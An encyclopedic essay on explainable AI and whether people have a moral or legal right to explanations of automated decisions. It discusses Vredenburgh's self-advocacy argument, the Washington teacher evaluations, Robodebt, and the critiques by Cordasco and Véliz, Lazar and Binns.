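# Explainable AI and the Right to Explanation

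## Automated decisions, opacity and the demand for reasons

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to give people a true and usable account of why an automated system produces its outputs. A right to explanation is a claim to such an account that a person could make when a lender, employer or public office uses an automated system to decide something important about them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone has this right and what it would entitle them to, and engineers disagree about whether current methods could satisfy it. In this debate, the decision-subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the institution or official that makes the decision and is accountable for it, with or without a computer's help.

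### The Washington teachers

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021), a central philosophical paper, opens with a case from Washington, D.C.'s public schools. In 2009 the district introduced IMPACT, an evaluation system that gave every teacher a single score between 100 and 400 at the end of the school year (Dee and Wyckoff 2017). For some reading and mathematics teachers, half of that score came from a "value-added" model, a statistical estimate of how much the teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. A contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, did the calculations. In 2011 the district dismissed 206 teachers for poor performance.

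One of them was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose case Bill Turque reported for the Washington Post in *'Creative ... motivating' and fired* (2012). Mathematica predicted that her pupils would average 59 out of 99 in reading, based on their fourth-grade scores, the results of other pupils in the city with the same scores, and factors such as attendance and poverty. Her class averaged 54.2, and in mathematics it fell more than six points short of the prediction. Classroom observers had given her 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings counted for only 35 percent of her evaluation. She was rated "minimally effective" for the second year running, which exposed her to dismissal.

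Wysocki suspected that someone had inflated her pupils' fourth-grade scores, which would have made the prediction for her class too high. Fourteen of her 25 pupils came from a school where the test's publishers had found unusually many erasures on the previous year's answer sheets, with wrong answers changed to right ones. Some pupils with "advanced" scores, she said, could barely read. She appealed on these grounds, but the panel replied that cheating investigations lay outside its remit and that the score therefore remained valid. Jason Kamras, the district's head of personnel, called the erasure data "suggestive" but maintained that the district had treated her fairly.

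Another teacher, Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, wanted to know how the scores worked. According to *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016), she pressed Kamras for months, and he told her to wait for a forthcoming technical report. She asked him how he could justify "evaluating people by a measure for which you are unable to provide explanation".

O'Neil calls the model a black box and a corporate secret. Alex Resch, who helped to build it, rejects this. In *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD* (2016), he points to five public technical reports covering 2010 to 2014, and adds that only about a fifth of teachers had value-added scores and that the district later cut the scores' weight from 50 to 35 percent. Resch seems to be right about secrecy, at least for the years after the reports came out. There is also evidence that IMPACT did some good. Announcing two studies of the system, the University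 of Virginia reported meaningful improvement in teachers' effectiveness. But a technical report does not explain an individual teacher's score, and some scores were wrong. In *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*, Ujifusa (2014) reported that miscalculations for 2012–13 had given 44 of 440 teachers the wrong rating. Half of those ratings were too low, and the district had fired one teacher because of the mistake.

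### How past cases become a score, and a score a decision

The simplest scoring systems need no machine learning. In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a credit score that starts at 800 points and drops by 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry. An applicant with three late payments and no inquiries can work out on paper that their score is 725.

A machine-learning model gets its rules from past cases instead. Pasquale imagines a lender that collects 500 facts about each of 100,000 former borrowers: websites they visited, groceries they bought, the music they played, voting and arrest records. The lender also knows how each loan ended. In his example 80,000 borrowers repaid on time, 10,000 paid late and 10,000 defaulted. Training consists in finding a formula that connects the facts to the outcomes. In one of the plainest such formulas, logistic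 regression, the model multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀₀*x*₅₀₀

Here *b* is a constant that sets the starting level. The computer begins with arbitrary weights, compares the probabilities they produce with what the borrowers actually did, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished formula then uses a new applicant's 500 facts to calculate a probability of repayment. A neural network links many sums of roughly this kind, each feeding the next, so it may have millions of weights, and few of them correspond to anything a person would recognise as a consideration.

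People make choices at every stage. Someone has to define a good outcome, and Pasquale notes that a borrower who keeps paying late fees may be more profitable than one who always pays on time. Someone also has to clean the data. In his example, a lender deletes a record of fifty visits to a newspaper's website in one day, assuming that the browser had misfired.

A score doesn't decide anything until somebody attaches a rule to it, such as "lend if the probability of repayment exceeds 90 percent". The details of that rule can matter as much as the model. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, simulated a lender facing white and non-white applicants who all had a 95 percent chance of repaying. The cautious lender approved a loan only if the lower end of its margin of error was above 90 percent. In samples of 500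 people, when non-white applicants made up less than 30 percent, the margin of error around their estimate was wide enough for the lender to reject them all. An applicant who learned only her estimated probability would not know why she had been rejected. In Washington, likewise, Wysocki's value-added estimate led to her dismissal only when combined with the 50 percent weight and the rule about two poor years in a row, and officials had chosen both.

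### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who need to know the grounds for its outputs cannot discover or understand them. In an often-cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy. A company or state keeps the procedure to itself, perhaps to protect a trade advantage, stop people gaming the system, or hide something. The second is lack of expertise. *Data over dialogue* (2025) compares a layperson who inspects a model to a motorist who looks under the bonnet and understands no more than before. The third is the scale and style of the computation. Machine learning adjusts many quantities at once to fit a mathematical target, and people do not reason that way, so even a designer who can see every weight may be unable to say why the system treated a given case as it did.

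The causes of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure laws and reverse engineering can overcome secrecy, and outsiders have tried to reverse engineer the German credit score SCHUFA. Publishing the code does little for people who cannot read it, who need training or an expert acting for them. When a model's scale makes it hard to understand, the options are a model simple enough to follow directly or a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

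*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends Burrell's list to eight sources of opacity. The additions include lost knowledge, as when the last programmers who understand an old COBOL system retire, and dependence on colleagues whose work one cannot check. The paper also suggests finding the source in a given case by asking first whether anyone is concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts can follow it. If they can, the opacity probably comes from something laypeople lack.

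On this test, IMPACT is a less unusual case than its reputation suggests. If Resch is right, nobody was hiding the model once the reports were public, and the contractor's statisticians who built it understood it. It was opaque to everybody else, apparently including the officials who used the scores to fire people. This does not weaken Vredenburgh's argument, which she applies to any institution whose rules people cannot discover. Her other opening example, Kafka's *The Trial*, involves no computers.

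Large neural networks are harder to explain because even experts do not fully understand their predictions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers also lack a full understanding of how a network learns, partly because small differences at the start of training can have large effects later.

### Three kinds of transparency

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher of science, focuses on systems that are opaque even to skilled people with full access to them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), she distinguishes three things such people might know about a system.

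Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it. Scientists assemble them from separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and programmers add local patches with no basis in theory to make the parts work together. After enough patches, nobody can be sure that the program still follows the algorithm it was meant to implement.

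Structural transparency is knowledge of how code implements an algorithm. Two programs can be meant to implement the same mathematics, and one can do it wrongly. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, compared the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had not noticed.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and reading the code will not reveal the error.

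Creel insists that a person can have any one of these without the others, which matters for deciding what to disclose. Wysocki's complaint concerned the run, because she doubted the fourth-grade scores used as input. She could have mastered the value-added formula and checked every line of code without finding a fault. The public reports that Resch cites, however thorough, would have been little help to her.

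### Kinds of explanation

People who ask "why?" may want different kinds of explanation, and Vredenburgh distinguishes three. A causal explanation describes what brought an outcome about. An explanation by motivating reasons gives the considerations that an agent took to count in favour of acting and acted on. These two can differ. For example, if Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she has fallen ill, the illness caused her failure but was not a reason she acted on. A normative explanation gives the reasons that actually count in favour of an action. For an institution, that means the rule it applied and the case for having such a rule or for applying it in this instance.

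All three kinds of explanation apply to Wysocki's dismissal. The cause was that her pupils' results fell below the forecast and the weighting brought her total below the threshold. The officials' motivating reason was presumably that they took the score as good evidence of weak teaching. A normative explanation would have to show that a shortfall against a forecast is a good reason to dismiss someone, and that it was one in her case, given the erasures. Bax used the word "justify", so she was asking for a normative explanation, which a full printout of the calculation would not have given her.

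Explanations also differ in what they explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one specific decision. Before deciding, a lender can describe what data the system considers, what the score is for and how it will affect the interest rate. The lender can normally say which facts about an applicant counted, and how heavily, only after the decision. Simple models are an exception, because an applicant who has the full scorecard can predict her own result. Bax's question was about the system, and answering it might not have helped Wysocki, who wanted a specific decision explained when she wrote to the central office asking how her score could be "so OUTRAGEOUSLY different from ALL my other data". An answer to her question might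 likewise not have helped Bax.

### A legal right and a moral right

European law has covered automated decisions since the 1990s, but the present debate dates from 2016, when the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that summer that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation, and the phrase spread quickly through the press and the technical literature. Within a year, Wachter and colleagues replied that the regulation contained no such right, at least not for specific decisions. Lawyers have argued over its wording ever since.

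Philosophers asked instead what counts as an adequate explanation. Vredenburgh told Stanford HAI, in *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), that the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" had made her wonder what an explanation was supposed to be. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that "an opaque algorithm made this decision" is meaningful information of a sort, but plainly inadequate as an explanation for most purposes. Deciding what would be adequate requires asking what explanations are for, and whether people ought to have them regardless of what the statute provides.

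A legal right exists where legislation or a court has created it, which we can check by reading the texts. A moral right is a claim that people have on one another whether or not any law recognises it. A person can have one without the other. The GDPR gave no rights to a schoolteacher in Washington, so if Bax was entitled to an answer, her entitlement was moral. A legislature could also require explanations because they are useful, even if nobody is morally owed them.

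Taylor points out that showing explanations would be good does not show that anyone has a moral right to them, because a right has to be important enough to justify the burden it puts on whoever must provide the explanation. A right also gives the individual an objection that aggregate benefits do not automatically defeat. Vredenburgh told Stanford HAI that a person can accept that a system is better overall and still complain that it violates her rights. Vredenburgh thinks a claim to explanation can be important enough to justify the burden, and she bases it on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy.

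## The argument from informed self-advocacy

In Kafka's *The Trial*, police arrest Josef K. on a charge that nobody will name, and officials kill him a year later. Vredenburgh finds two sources of horror in the story. The punishment is arbitrary, because K. had no way of learning the rules and so could not have avoided it by obeying them. It is also inevitable, because he cannot answer a charge without knowing what it is. K. lacks informed self-advocacy because he can neither make his concerns known to the people who decide about him nor look after his own interests under their rules.

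To get from an interest in self-advocacy to a right, Vredenburgh borrows an account from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who describes rights as "constraints on the discretion of individuals or institutions to act". What justifies such a constraint is that unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results, and that the constraint is a necessary and feasible way to prevent them. Constraints also burden the people they bind and sometimes third parties, so the burden has to be tolerable. She takes the test of tolerability from Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory that asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. The argument of *The Right to Explanation* then runs roughly as follows:

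1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy, because institutions that are hierarchical and unavoidable are fair and legitimate only if the people under them can advocate for themselves.
2. Opacity, whether in algorithms or in bureaucracies, threatens this interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect the interest, because alternatives such as bare evidence of wrongdoing protect it less well.
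4. A duty to give explanations has a tolerable cost, meaning that nobody who bears the cost could reasonably reject the duty.
5. A constraint on decision-makers amounts to a right if it protects a weighty, widespread interest from a threat, is necessary for doing so and has a tolerable cost.
6. Therefore people subject to such institutions have a right to explanation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most of the argument's difficulties come from the tension between premises 3 and 4, since a fuller explanation protects people better but is more burdensome to provide.

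### Representation, agency and accountability

Vredenburgh divides self-advocacy into three abilities. One is representation, the ability to get one's interests and values into the decision-makers' deliberations, above all about what the rules should be. She thinks people should have an equal opportunity to influence decisions in public life. Employees and customers of a private firm usually have no such claim, but they still have an interest in the firm taking them into account, and they often know their interests better than the firm does.

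Agency, in her special sense, is the ability to learn the rules and plan one's future conduct to meet them, perhaps over years, as someone might to qualify for a profession. Accountability involves putting right past mistakes and unfair treatment. Agency depends partly on accountability, because nobody has much reason to spend three years on a qualification if a clerical error could cancel it and they couldn't appeal.

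Clubs and families have rules too, but Vredenburgh confines the right to explanation to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, the people at the top can impose duties, back them with sanctions and use discretion in handing out benefits and burdens. They may not know how a rule affects the people below, who may not know what the rule is. Some non-voluntary institutions, such as courts, exercise coercive power that people can't avoid. Others distribute goods so important that declining to take part is not a real option.

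The second sort of non-voluntary institution is important to the argument because it extends the right from the state to private business. Vredenburgh responds to the objection that customers can walk away from a bank by arguing that the institution matters more than the single bank. In a society where people need to borrow to carry out a reasonable plan of life, they can refuse a particular lender but can't sensibly do without credit. The interest in self-advocacy likewise comes from living in a society of large, rule-governed organisations, unlike the right to life, which rests on stable features of human nature.

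In such institutions, she argues, self-advocacy is a condition of legitimacy. Most people accept that a state may punish someone only if that person had the opportunity to obey the law. Competition for scarce positions is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what counts. Yet the power and complexity that make self-advocacy important also make it hard to see how institutions work. Vredenburgh gives the example of online platforms that use an algorithm to calculate workers' ratings from live data and automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

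### What decision-makers would owe

The right is a claim right, which means the decision-maker has a duty to provide the explanation. If people were only free to ask, the decision-maker could choose whether and how to answer, and the right is supposed to limit that discretion. Vredenburgh works out what the explanation must contain by asking what information people need to exercise each of the three abilities.

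Representation and accountability mainly need a normative explanation, which gives the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. She illustrates this with the US Federal Communications Commission, which asked the public in 2017 to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known which considerations mattered. American agencies therefore publish a notice that explains the need for a new rule, the authority for it and the reasons behind it, and citizens can weigh those reasons against their own concerns. The standard is fairly modest. A decision-maker has to give some information about why the rule is appropriate, but not a justification that every reasonable citizen would accept.

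To exercise agency, people mainly need a causal explanation, but not an account of how the computer reached one particular result. Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to supply generalisations about a population, such as what tends to make borrowers repay, and the rule that determines which of these factors the lender rewards. A borrower can become a better risk in several ways, and a given scoring system may favour one ratio of debts over another. Someone who knows both the generalisations and the rule can choose what to change.

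She thinks this also discourages gaming. If a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a proxy for student welfare, a university can build a gym and rise in the ranking without making its students better off. Telling people what produces the desired outcome encourages them to pursue that instead. The reply is only partly convincing, because the explanation also has to include the rule, and if the rule is stated in terms of proxies, people learn which proxies to acquire.

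### Kyle Behm and the limits of evidence

An obvious challenge to premise 3 is that people who want to hold an institution to account might need only evidence that something has gone wrong, which is usually easier to produce than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses a case that seems to show this. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but no employer since then had complained about his behaviour. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint alleging that the tests were discriminatory with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces American law on job discrimination.

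Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm. One word from a friend was enough to start a complaint.

Vredenburgh asks us to imagine other Kyles whose fathers are not lawyers. They hear the same word, and most of them do nothing, because they can't tell that it is evidence of anything. She makes the same point about employers who treat applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. She doubts that the scores are a good sign of it. An applicant who learns only that she was rejected because of her score can't make that objection, because she doesn't know what the employer took the score to show. If the employer has to state its reason, she can dispute it.

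This shows that bare evidence is often useless to people without expertise. It less clearly shows that they need an explanation, since the other Kyles most obviously lack a lawyer. An advocate with access to the test results of thousands of applicants might help them more than any statement of reasons. Vredenburgh herself says the case does not show that employers owe explanations for all or most of their decisions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that cases in which only an explanation will do are too rare and scattered to ground a right.

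*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, gives a cleaner example. In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or look after himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. The building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records and reports whether it has found anything disqualifying. CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying record but did not give the date, nature or outcome of any charge, and the manager turned Mikhail down without knowing what the record was. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, which was evidence that something was wrong, but his mother could not use it to contest the decision because neither she nor the manager knew what he was accused of.

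Rubel and colleagues go further than Vredenburgh. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, which includes the ability to control one's beliefs and attitudes by evaluating the world and one's place in it. They argue that respect for a person's autonomy requires information for both. If they are right, Arroyo had a claim to know the reason even after it was too late to act on it, whereas a right based on self-advocacy offers less to someone who can no longer act.

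### The dilemma

The most serious objection Vredenburgh considers concerns cost. An explanation has to be true, because people who act on a false one change their behaviour for nothing or challenge the wrong thing. It also has to be intelligible. But a simple explanation may leave out the factors that mattered, and a detailed one may be usable only by experts and people who can afford to hire them. A decision-maker could avoid this problem by tailoring each explanation to its recipient, but it would then have to collect extensive data about people, record every decision in detail and pay staff to turn all this into plain language. So it looks as if any explanation cheap enough to provide will be ineffective.

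She replies that people are owed only a high-level description of the rules, and that experts should help them use it free of charge. In Creel's terms, this is functional transparency without structural or run transparency. A lender may keep its complex model for making decisions. To explain those decisions, it can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test whether the two give the same answers on new cases. She thinks organisations are similar, because officials use their own rules of thumb in grey areas but the shared rules still explain most of what they do. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reads her as accepting somewhat inaccurate explanations so long as they are accurate enough for the stakes.

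Vredenburgh cites decision-makers' existing duties as evidence that they can bear the burden of giving explanations. British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action, and American lenders have to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. She also cites an Australian welfare scheme as evidence that such general explanations can help people correct mistakes in their own cases.

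### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight in which they received benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded money back.

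Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. Her job then ends. From January to June she earns nothing, truthfully reports this and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight.

| | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight (26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
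| Earnings reported for benefits | no claim | A$0 |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | none | A$1,000 |

The calculation makes it look as if she concealed A$13,000. The size of the debt depends on how the benefit falls as income rises. If, for simplicity, it falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$200, then earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced her payment by A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the department would demand A$5,200 from someone who owed nothing. *The Right to Explanation* gives the divisor as 24, but a year has 26 fortnights, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission also refers to one twenty-sixth of annual income.

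Once this woman knows the general rule, she can see what went wrong without her file, the source code or an account of any official's thinking. Vredenburgh reports that campaigners publicised the method and that people used it to correct mistaken debts. The rule was also most likely to fail for recognisable groups. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* identifies people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

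The official record partly supports her. In April 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, published *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). It found that many people who complained had not realised that the department would average their income unless they entered it fortnight by fortnight, so they could hardly defend themselves against the averaging. The first letters left out the telephone number of the team responsible, and staff on the general lines often didn't know how the system worked.

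However, a person who knew the rule and understood exactly why a debt was wrong might still have no payslips to prove it. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and the department had stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves. Glenn describes the average as covering the recorded period of employment, which may be shorter than the year. If so, the woman in the example would avoid a false debt if the tax records showed that her job ended in December, but a casual worker whose hours varied within one long job would not.

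Knowing the method did not lead investigators to the right verdict either. The Ombudsman's office knew about the averaging and was still satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a royal commission found in 2023 that the results were frequently inaccurate and that the method did not comply with the Social Security Act. Another department had received advice in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and the Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

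The missing information concerned the justification for the rule. This supports Vredenburgh's insistence on reasons as well as rules. It also shows that a right to reasons is worth little if officials can give false ones and nobody can check them.

### Free experts, and when an opaque system must go

Explanations also take time and effort to use. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) observes that very few ordinary people have used their existing legal right to request the data that organisations hold on them, and predicts that fewer still would use a right to explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that people have other things to do with their lives, so she makes free experts and advocates part of the right.

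Vredenburgh's model is the caseworker. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. A caseworker explains the decision and can help overturn it. Vredenburgh thinks such help is affordable because most of what an expert needs to know concerns the institution and is the same for every client. An expert who sees many clients can also notice patterns that no single client could. If dozens of people like Behm came to the same advocate after failing the same test, the advocate would have grounds to demand that employers justify it. But Vredenburgh does not estimate the cost of providing this help, and premise 4 depends on it.

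Some systems may be so complex that even an expert could describe them only in abstract and somewhat inaccurate terms. A simplified account could then do harm by hiding unfair treatment while giving people an illusion of understanding. Vredenburgh doubts that there are many such cases but accepts that there are some. She would allow some opaque systems, because accurate ones can help distribute benefits and burdens fairly. In her view, there is no right to explanation when little depends on the decision. When a high-stakes system distributes harms or entitlements, such as punishments or welfare payments, the right rules out any opaque procedure that leaves people without the opportunity to understand how to conform to the rules, and the case for human experts is also stronger.

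She is more permissive about high-stakes systems that distribute benefits, such as jobs. Fair competition requires candidates to be equally well placed to understand the criteria, but not to reach any absolute level of understanding. Explanations can therefore be more abstract, and the free expert could be an AI system that answers questions. The duty also varies between societies. A mistaken loan refusal does more damage, and calls for a more personal explanation, where incomes are very unequal and poorer people need loans to get an education. If the government makes banks use several different scoring models, each model matters less.

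The argument depends heavily on the distinction between entitlements and benefits, and credit is hard to classify as either. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when she compares it with hiring. Taken strictly, her guidance would then bar lenders from using any model whose criteria applicants cannot learn to meet, however well it predicts repayment.

### The price in accuracy

In 2026 the ethicists Cordasco and Véliz published an objection on this point in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They grant that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, but they argue that an explanation must be reliable and verifiable to serve it. A reliable explanation tracks the truth about the decision, and a verifiable one can be checked by someone else. Decision-makers can easily meet both requirements when they set the criteria in advance. In what the paper calls open-ended decision environments,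 they have to discover the criteria as they go, and there reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy.

Suppose a laboratory hiring a researcher publishes a points scheme, so that rejected candidates can check the result if the panel sticks to it. The panel might then find that one candidate has a skill that nobody thought to list but that matters more than anything in the scheme. Sticking to the scheme would mean hiring a weaker researcher. The panel could choose better by following its judgement, but the reasons it gave afterwards might be a tidied version of its members' actual reasons, and rejected candidates could not tell. Cordasco and Véliz hold that this trade-off between checkable reasons and better decisions arises in human decisions and has a structural counterpart in AI systems. Requiring what they call thick explanation would therefore make decisions systematically worse,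 and self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right. Where people are owed such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

This objection applies to premise 4 and leaves the interest and the threat to it in place. In her dilemma, Vredenburgh weighs the effort of producing explanations against the effort of understanding them. The objection adds the harm that worse decisions do to other people, which she mostly leaves out. These are the patients, borrowers and job candidates whose cases a less accurate procedure gets wrong.

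Vredenburgh's most direct answer would be that she never asked for thick explanations. A lender that decides with its complex model and explains with simpler rules keeps the model's accuracy. But the explanation may then be unreliable, and she agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. If the simple rules match the complex model in 95 cases out of 100, the other five people receive explanations that do not fit the decisions made about them, and none of them can tell. Any extra accuracy the complex model has must come from these five cases, because they are the only ones in which it and the simple rules differ.

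Vredenburgh would do better to point to the limits of the right. Many of the institutions that matter most to her, such as criminal courts and benefit offices, ought to apply criteria set in advance, because people have to be able to comply with them. In Robodebt, the law already determined how income affected a payment, so there were no criteria to discover. Checking what people had earned each fortnight would have been more accurate than averaging, and easier to explain. Cordasco and Véliz could reply that legality explains why people were owed an explanation there. But Vredenburgh values self-advocacy because unavoidable institutions would be neither fair nor legitimate without it, so her justification is close to theirs. In hiring, where the objection is strongest, her right already requires less, mainly that employers justify themselves when there is evidence of unfairness. *Accuracy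 is not all you need!* (2026) suggests another answer, which is to let opaque systems support decisions without largely replacing the people who make and explain them.

Credit remains a hard case for her because she counts it as an entitlement, yet lenders that use machine learning derive their criteria from repayment records. She could say that an applicant's complaint about a refusal they cannot understand outweighs the gain from better predictions, since rights do not automatically yield to aggregate benefits. But a contractualist must consider the complaints of everyone affected, including applicants whom a simpler and less accurate model would wrongly refuse. The strength of those applicants' complaint depends on how much accuracy a lender would lose by using rules that people can follow, and researchers disagree about whether it would lose any.

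## Explanations owed to the public

Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person a decision is about. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. He considers Vredenburgh's argument complementary to his own, but he starts from the power that automated systems give to the people who run them, and asks what citizens would need to know for that power to be acceptable.

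### Governing power

According to Lazar, A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes and B can't do the same in return. Computers allow fewer people to have this power over more people. American courts, for instance, use a risk score called COMPAS in decisions about whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the past, anyone who wanted that influence had to go through the legislatures or the courts.

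Some of this power is governing power, the power to settle, apply and enforce the norms an institution works by. A benefits agency uses this power when it decides what counts as an overpayment, and so does a social media company when it decides which posts to take down.

Lazar accepts that power can do good, for example by protecting the weak from the strong, but he thinks it needs a defence because on its face it conflicts with individual liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-government. If A has power over B, B risks wrongful interference and the two don't relate as equals. A society in which A decides for everyone does not govern itself. Good results can outweigh these objections, but not if a less objectionable method would have done about as well.

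It matters how people use power and who holds it, as well as what they achieve with it. Legitimate use means staying within set limits, following rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike, and remaining open to challenge and removal. Authority means having a right to the power, and Lazar assumes that the right to governing power comes from democratic authorisation. People ruled by a wise and benign dictator would still have good reason to overthrow him.

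### Why citizens must be able to tell

Lazar next argues for a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to work out whether those who govern it do so legitimately and with proper authority. The case for this is partly practical, since citizens can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether the officials follow them. But Lazar also makes the stronger claim that publicity is itself part of legitimacy and authority. Social relations depend partly on how the people in them understand them, so he thinks that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals don't have an equal relationship with those in power.

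To show that authority works the same way, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but this person can't prove he is one. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give these people authority and failed.

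The example is less decisive than Lazar thinks. If a record of the draw turned up a week later, many people would say that the constables had been constables all along and only lacked proof. On that view, publicity is evidence of authority, not part of it. Most of his argument still holds, though, because citizens who can't get the evidence have no good reason to obey and no way of knowing when to object.

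Citizens can judge legitimacy and authority only if they know who makes decisions and how, which is why there is a duty to explain. An opaque system prevents them from judging this even if its results are good. Lazar compares a community that relies on such a system to a man who makes every decision by his horoscope and happens to do well. The man has less control over his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. If an opaque system reaches the correct decision about one person, that person may have no complaint, but everyone else can complain that someone is governing them without their knowing how.

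Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data its developers trained it on, and whether a slightly different input, or an equally accurate model, would have reversed the result. They also need an audit trail linking each decision to a person with authority to make it. Little of this concerns the model's internal workings. In Robodebt, one of his examples, the important discovery was that the system averaged people's incomes. Lazar writes that the averaging rule had been ruled unconstitutional in the 1990s, whereas the royal commission found that it did not comply with the Social Security Act. On either account, people could criticise the rule without understanding any software.

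The duty is also less demanding than it first appears. Decision-makers must be able to explain a decision when called on, but they need not explain every one, and they can often explain a whole system at once. Where public disclosure would let people game a system or help an enemy, Lazar would have officials explain the system privately to elected representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI. This answers the worry about secrecy but weakens the original requirement, because citizens must then take their representatives' word.

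### Reasons that everyone could accept

Citizens who receive an explanation still need a standard for judging it. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses a loan and the customer demands a justification. The bank could cite its model's past success, the scientific rigour of its psychometric test or even divine providence, and the customer might believe in none of them. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns (2017) asks whose standards should prevail. If the bank's do, giving reasons becomes a formality that approves whatever the system produces, but if the customer's do, one person with unusual views could veto even an accurate and fair system.

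Binns's answer is public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls revived in the twentieth century. On this view, the rules a society imposes on its members must be justifiable by principles that all reasonable members could accept. Controversial doctrines don't qualify as such principles, even if they are true. In an example Binns takes from the philosopher David Estlund, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the Pope really does know God's will. Equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity are more likely to qualify.

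This standard constrains both decision-makers and the people they make decisions about. A landlord's scoring system fails it if the system has learned from past decisions to reject tenants of one religion. But if someone corrects the data, a tenant who benefited from the bias can't complain about losing that advantage, because belonging to a favoured religion is not a reason that others could accept. If a decision-maker can only say that a neural network produced the result, Binns thinks we may decide that the justification fails by default. In other cases, a system's purpose may matter more than its workings. For example, people may learn more about a search engine from knowing whether it favours popular or novel results than from knowing how it ranks them.

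The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues from the same idea that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify their automated decisions when these affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure adds that institutions can often meet this duty more reliably than explanatory software.

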